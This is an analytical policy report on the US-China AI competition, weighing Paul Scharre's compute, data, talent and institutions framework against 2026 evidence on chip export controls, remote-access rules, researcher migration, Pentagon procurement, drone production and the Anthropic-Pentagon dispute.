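Feith, who handled technology policy at the National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate that compute is likely to be the decisive factor in the competition. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) calls compute the real American advantage and puts it at about nine to one, though that figure and Feith's measure different things.

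| What the estimate compares | Estimate | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Power of Nvidia's leading chips and of Huawei's best | 5 to 8 times greater, and possibly 17 times by 2027 | Feith |
| Huawei's production of AI computing capacity in 2026 and that of the United States | 1 to 2 percent of the American total | Feith, from the Institute for Progress |
| All AI compute in the United States and in China | about 9 to 1 | Parrack |
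| Compute of one leading American laboratory and of a Chinese counterpart | about 3.5 to 1 | Parrack |

The second and third rows look hard to reconcile. The Institute for Progress expects American production in 2026 to equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's to equal 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. If China had only Huawei's chips, it would be much further behind than nine to one. Other Chinese chipmakers and older stocks account for some of the difference, but American chips that Chinese firms bought legally or smuggled in presumably account for a good part of it. For now, China's position seems to depend more on how many American chips reach it than on how fast Huawei improves.

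Parrack asks whether the United States could slow AI research for safety without putting itself at too great a disadvantage. He estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes a laboratory's research about 1.9 times faster, roughly the square root of the increase, because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. He assumes no such loss when running finished models, so nine times the compute would support about nine times as many AI workers in the economy and the armed forces.

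Parrack calls the ninefold American lead in compute a minimum because the lead in compute left for running models can be larger. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each spends half a unit on research, the United States has 8.5 units left for running models and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to 1. That margin would be large even if the original estimate were well off. But he adds that the American lead in AI is "functionally illusory" as long as China can distil American models or steal them.

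Anthropic agrees that compute is the most important ingredient and calls the controls "incredibly successful", but it competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls restrain. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also proposes compute as the main measure of the competition. It argues that analysts alternate between praising and condemning export controls because they have not settled what success would look like.

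Chan, a scholar of Chinese technology policy who testified to a House committee in April 2026, was more doubtful. He wrote that the United States would hold the decisive advantage "if everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI". He also attributed China's compute shortage to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. Even without controls, Chinese companies spending at Alibaba's rate could not have bought nearly as many chips as these American companies, so the controls do not account for the whole gap.

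### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Gross had asked how far export controls spur rivals to do catch-up research, which remains the hardest question for both sides. Feith says the controls do not drive successful Chinese chipmaking. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and its leaders wanted self-reliance long before 2022. In his view, selling China more chips would only subsidise its pursuit of self-reliance.

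His examples show that China can build an industry without being cut off from foreign suppliers, but not that cutting it off has no effect. Scharre's mechanism from 2023, in which Chinese data centres switch to domestic chips because they are the safer choice, is still plausible. Feith's case is better supported on results, since Huawei's latest chip in June 2026 still lagged the four-year-old H100. Controls can strengthen China's wish to make its own chips and still keep it from making good ones for years by denying it equipment.

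The H200 sales tested Scharre's earlier plan by offering Chinese companies a chance to stay dependent on American chips, which Beijing was reluctant to allow. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so American caution is unlikely to be the only reason so few arrived.

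In August China cleared the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited by Technopolis News, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better chips from Nvidia. Feith allows that some in China may also have been holding out for Blackwells, or already getting better chips through smugglers and foreign data centres. If any of these explanations is right, offering to sell chips was not enough to keep China dependent, which is a problem for the strategy Scharre proposed in 2023.

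### Sales, rented chips and Congress at the end of 2026

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper line, which includes the H200, in the third quarter of 2026. On 17 November, days after Huang's departure, it announced that it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecasts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Sales had stopped for the time being, although the US had not reinstated the ban that Scharre wanted.

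By then attention had moved to chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can get most of the benefit of owning processors by renting them in a Malaysian data centre. Feith says Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries had apparently been able to buy Blackwell servers outright until the Commerce Department issued a clarification in May 2026. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which Kessler runs, moved against renting with a new rule. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, BIS (2026) states in its announcement.

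The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, unless they belong to an American company.

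The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. At the third quarter's rate, sales of Hopper chips to China would have been less than $10 billion a year. Some of the forecast loss involves customers with no connection to China, but the comparison suggests that the H200 argument may have been about the smaller of two routes.

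Congress had been working on the same problem. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The act would give the Commerce Department clear authority to control chip rentals as well as shipments. In June Feith was still urging the Senate to pass it, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to align their equipment controls with American ones. The Overwatch Act would limit chip exports by law and require the department to notify Congress before approving sensitive sales. According to Lawfare, the Overwatch bill reflects a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy.

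The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to build in ways to verify where their products are, as the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* notes. These bills would still matter after the November rule, because one administration can undo another's rules. The Trump administration withdrew the Biden administration's own restriction on remote access, which had been issued in Biden's last days in office.

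## Talent and military adoption: the advice and what followed

In 2023, Scharre recommended that the United States admit more highly skilled immigrants, screen them better for espionage, and keep Chinese students and researchers coming.

### The espionage objection

Scharre's advice followed from his point that the United States can outmatch China's larger population only by recruiting from the whole world. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Lindsay raised the security objection that Chinese scientists can learn in America and pass on what they know without moving back. Scharre proposed screening people before they arrive and investigating afterwards, without cutting off the flow of scientists.

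In his April 2023 article, Scharre gave the example of Charles Lieber, a former chair of Harvard's chemistry department. In 2021 a jury convicted Lieber of lying to federal authorities and of tax fraud for hiding the salary of $50,000 a month that China's Thousand Talents Plan paid him. Lieber is American, so turning away Chinese students would not have stopped him. His case supports Scharre's preference for investigating people over excluding students, though one case in chemistry is weak evidence of how much AI knowledge leaks.

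Screening also has a downside. Lindsay asked whether Chinese researchers might stop coming if they expected discrimination, and Scharre called that "a real threat". The problem had already begun by then. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes long visa delays from 2018 onwards and a series of high-profile indictments, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Scharre wanted both tighter screening and a warm welcome, but he did not say how much screening would be too much.

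### Where top researchers work now

Much of the evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Analysts sample researchers with accepted papers, use the country of each researcher's undergraduate degree as a rough sign of origin, and record where they work now. The think tank MacroPolo did this for 2019 and 2022, and Carnegie China published figures for 2025 in September 2026. The Carnegie figures below come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

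| Share of top AI researchers working in | 2019 (MacroPolo) | 2022 (MacroPolo) | 2022 (Carnegie China) | 2025 (Carnegie China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59% | 42% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| China | 11% | 28% | 27.1% | 40.6% |

The two American figures for 2022 differ by more than four points, so the studies must have counted somewhat differently. Both show the same trend, though, and China overtook the United States between 2022 and 2025. Peking and Tsinghua universities now head the ranking of institutions, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026).

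A falling share does not mean that researchers left. If the total number of top researchers grew by more than 36 percent between 2022 and 2025, the number working in the United States rose. Counts based on conference papers also miss people at companies that keep their methods secret, so they probably undercount researchers at the leading American laboratories.

Sheehan and Zhuang tested directly whether researchers were leaving the United States. In MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors, 100 had come from China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. Despite years of worsening relations, the share who remained, 87 percent, was close to the 90 percent that Scharre quoted for doctoral graduates in 2023. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) puts the loss across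 the sciences at about twice the 13 percent in this sample, though over a longer period.

The ten who went to China matter more than a retention rate reflects, because the rate gives everyone equal weight. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models.

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution seem to reach a gloomier conclusion in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026). They traced the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had never worked or studied at an institution outside China. Another 80 had an American affiliation at some point, and most of those are now in China, which Johnston and Zegart treat as a American failure to retain talent. But the sample includes only people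 who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Chinese researchers who settled in California would hardly ever appear in it, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion went home.

The study is better evidence that China can train its own experts, since over half of the DeepSeek authors with known careers had spent them entirely in China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates this when it calls the team behind DeepSeek's 2025 model "entirely educated in China".

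China has had much less success with foreigners. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had moved the other way. Damien Ma, the Carnegie study's lead author, also found that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen in three years, according to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with more of them staying in China, unless Ma means their share of the American workforce, which can rise even while a smaller proportion of each Chinese graduating class emigrates.

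Scharre was right that the world's engineers would rather move to America than to China. His 2023 claim that China's top scientists "don't stay in China" was weaker. China can gain on the United States without attracting foreigners if enough of its own graduates stay.

His picture of America drawing on 8 billion people was also too generous. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that 75 percent of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had first degrees from the United States or China, up from 58 percent in 2019. The rest of the world supplied only a quarter, and there are signs that this supply is shrinking too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks AI authors and inventors outside China. Its 12-month rolling average of net movement into the United States fell by more than 90 percent, from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, though it remained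 positive.

### Visas and recruiters

American policy has gone against Scharre's advice. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. TIME suggests the fee may hurt innovation. A large AI company can pay it for a researcher it badly wants, but a university department often can't. In October Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the United States was "just shooting ourselves in the foot" with its immigration policy.

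But the fee cannot explain the 2025 figures, because papers for that year's NeurIPS were due in May, four months before the fee existed, and China's share had been rising since 2019. Earlier visa trouble may have contributed. Better jobs in China also contributed, according to Sheehan, who told KrASIA that five or ten years earlier a Chinese researcher had to go to America to do the best work, but that this was no longer true by 2025.

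Beijing has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offered large research grants. Chinese companies are also recruiting. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou had booths at NeurIPS to attract people back from abroad, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher, from OpenAI. Given the 30-to-1 ratio, recruiting Chinese researchers abroad is probably helping China more than the visa is.

None of this research seems to be based on Scharre's framework. MacroPolo's first count dates from 2020, three years before the book. Sheehan and Zhuang list chips, the worldwide user bases of American companies, and talent as American strengths, which correspond to Scharre's compute, data and talent. But they never mention him, and anyone comparing the two countries might choose the same three.

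### Procurement, JEDI and Maven

Scharre's advice on institutions was to remove the obstacles between commercial AI and the armed forces. The first obstacle was the cost of selling to the Pentagon. He told Lindsay about a start-up among the first to use deep learning to identify objects in radar images. One of its earliest hires had to be a compliance officer, and it eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, which had enough staff to handle the paperwork. The Pentagon still got the technology, but it lost an independent company that could compete with the large contractors.

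Large firms can absorb those costs, but such firms can also cause delays. JEDI was a plan for a single cloud-computing system for the whole department, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021. In December 2022, more than three years after the first award and a week after ChatGPT came out, the department split a replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

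Google gave up its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and workers at Amazon and Microsoft also objected to military contracts. According to Scharre, military leaders "panicked" that they would lose access to AI altogether. By 2023 he thought they had been wrong, because new defence start-ups had appeared and every major technology company, including Google, was working with the military. He partly credits the Pentagon, which courted the industry and adopted ethical principles for AI that met many researchers' concerns.

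### The 2026 strategy and Replicator

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to cut the paperwork. Scharre (2026) describes a "barrier removal board" that meets every month and can waive restrictions that hinder AI, unless they come from legislation. Officials must also share data with authorised users and justify any refusal within seven days. The board could have helped the radar start-up only with the department's own rules.

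The department has also put large language models on its classified and unclassified networks. It reports that more than one million of the three million people with access have used them. That is a good start, but the total includes people who tried a chatbot only once as well as analysts who use one all day.

The record on drones is worse. The 2023 Replicator initiative was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly, but it produced only hundreds. Ukraine builds four million drones a year, while the US Army was buying 50,000. The Pentagon has since committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, at about $3,000 each, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028.

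Red tape explains only part of the shortfall. Small military drones descend from hobby drones, and the Chinese company DJI dominates the hobby market. The Pentagon won't depend on DJI, so it pays far more for American models, which often contain Chinese parts anyway. In this case the United States lacks the ability to make simple hardware cheaply, which has no obvious place in Scharre's four factors. He could count it under institutions, but that category would then cover almost any national weakness that isn't a shortage of data, chips or people.

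Scharre does give an example of the Pentagon moving quickly. The military had fought in Iraq and Afghanistan for years without fielding large numbers of armoured vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. In 2007 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, made them a priority, and the military fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon, which was using Anthropic's models, wanted access to them for "any lawful use", but Anthropic wanted limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Over 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a letter urging their companies to refuse the same demands. In April, more than 600 Google employees asked their company to keep its models out of all classified work.

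The Pentagon's position is defensible, because armed forces cannot easily plan around a supplier that decides which lawful missions its product may serve, and many people would rather leave that decision to an elected government. Scharre objects to how the department pursued it. The department needs the engineers who build these systems but cannot order them to help, and he thinks its leaders "mismanaged this crisis" by trying to coerce a company. The Pentagon had a precedent for persuasion, which had won back much of the industry after Maven.

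Scharre had told Lindsay that Chinese employees who signed such a letter would go to jail. That makes the dispute a specifically American problem. It also complicates his claim that talent is an American strength, because the researchers in San Francisco add to American military power only if they and their employers agree to it.

### A contest of adoption

Scharre now says that the military competition is "really a contest of adoption". Chinese models are only months behind, but in October 2025 he judged the US military to be five to ten years behind the frontier. He cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that the two sides in land wars from 1956 to 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. Scharre argues that if opponents usually have similar equipment, methods make the difference.

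The finding supports Scharre's argument less than it seems to. When both sides have similar equipment, methods can decide a war, but so can numbers, money and terrain. A three-year gap also mattered less then. A tank from 1970 could fight one from 1973 on fairly equal terms, whereas an AI model from 2023 is far outclassed in 2026. For AI, a gap of less than three years could be decisive if one side's forces used current models and the other's did not. Adoption is still important, but because it determines how old soldiers' technology is, which is a simpler reason than Scharre's.

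Scharre's estimate of five to ten years may already be too pessimistic. By his own account, the US military used large language models to prioritise targets and plan strikes against Iran in the spring of 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. The estimate is more plausible for reorganisation, which he thinks will be decisive in the end.

The American record with drones shows why reorganisation takes longer than buying equipment. Each service adopted only the changes that fitted how it saw itself. The army readily accepted automatic take-off and landing and let enlisted soldiers operate drones, while the air force resisted both because it thought of the operators as pilots. But the air force flew its drones from bases in the United States, where crews could work continuously. The army sent its operators to Iraq and Afghanistan with their units, so about two-thirds of them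 were at home between deployments, not flying.

Institutions are therefore the leading factor for the US armed forces, which would gain more from using AI better than from having slightly better models. But institutions are not enough, because adopting AI on a large scale also takes a lot of compute, which is why Scharre wants to restrict China's access to chips. When 80,000 Hours asked him which factor would prove decisive, he pointed to adoption by society as a whole, a position closer to Ding's than the one in his book.

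Scharre does not claim that the United States is ahead. China's leaders can impose changes quickly, including bad ones. He worries that the Chinese military might field a drone with a high failure rate simply because Xi Jinping told it to.

### Measuring adoption

Navies count ships and air forces count aircraft. Scharre wants the Pentagon to count several other things:

- the computing power available on its networks, in H100-equivalents, and how much of it is in use
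- monthly active users of AI models, and the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) they consume
- the amount of data the department holds, and how it uses that data
- whether AI has made particular jobs faster, cheaper or more accurate

Counts of chips and data measure compute and data again, within one organisation. Counts of users and tokens come closer to measuring adoption, but they are easy to inflate. An officer ordered to raise token use can have a model summarise documents that nobody reads. Only the last item measures whether the institution benefits from the technology. It is also the slowest and most expensive to collect, because someone has to compare the same work done with and without AI.

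A simpler measure to add would be the time between a model's commercial release and its routine use by ordinary units. The Pentagon could calculate this from its own records, which would give a measured figure in place of Scharre's five to ten years. Outsiders have no comparable figures for the Chinese military, so his judgement that the two sides are roughly level on institutions remains an informed guess.
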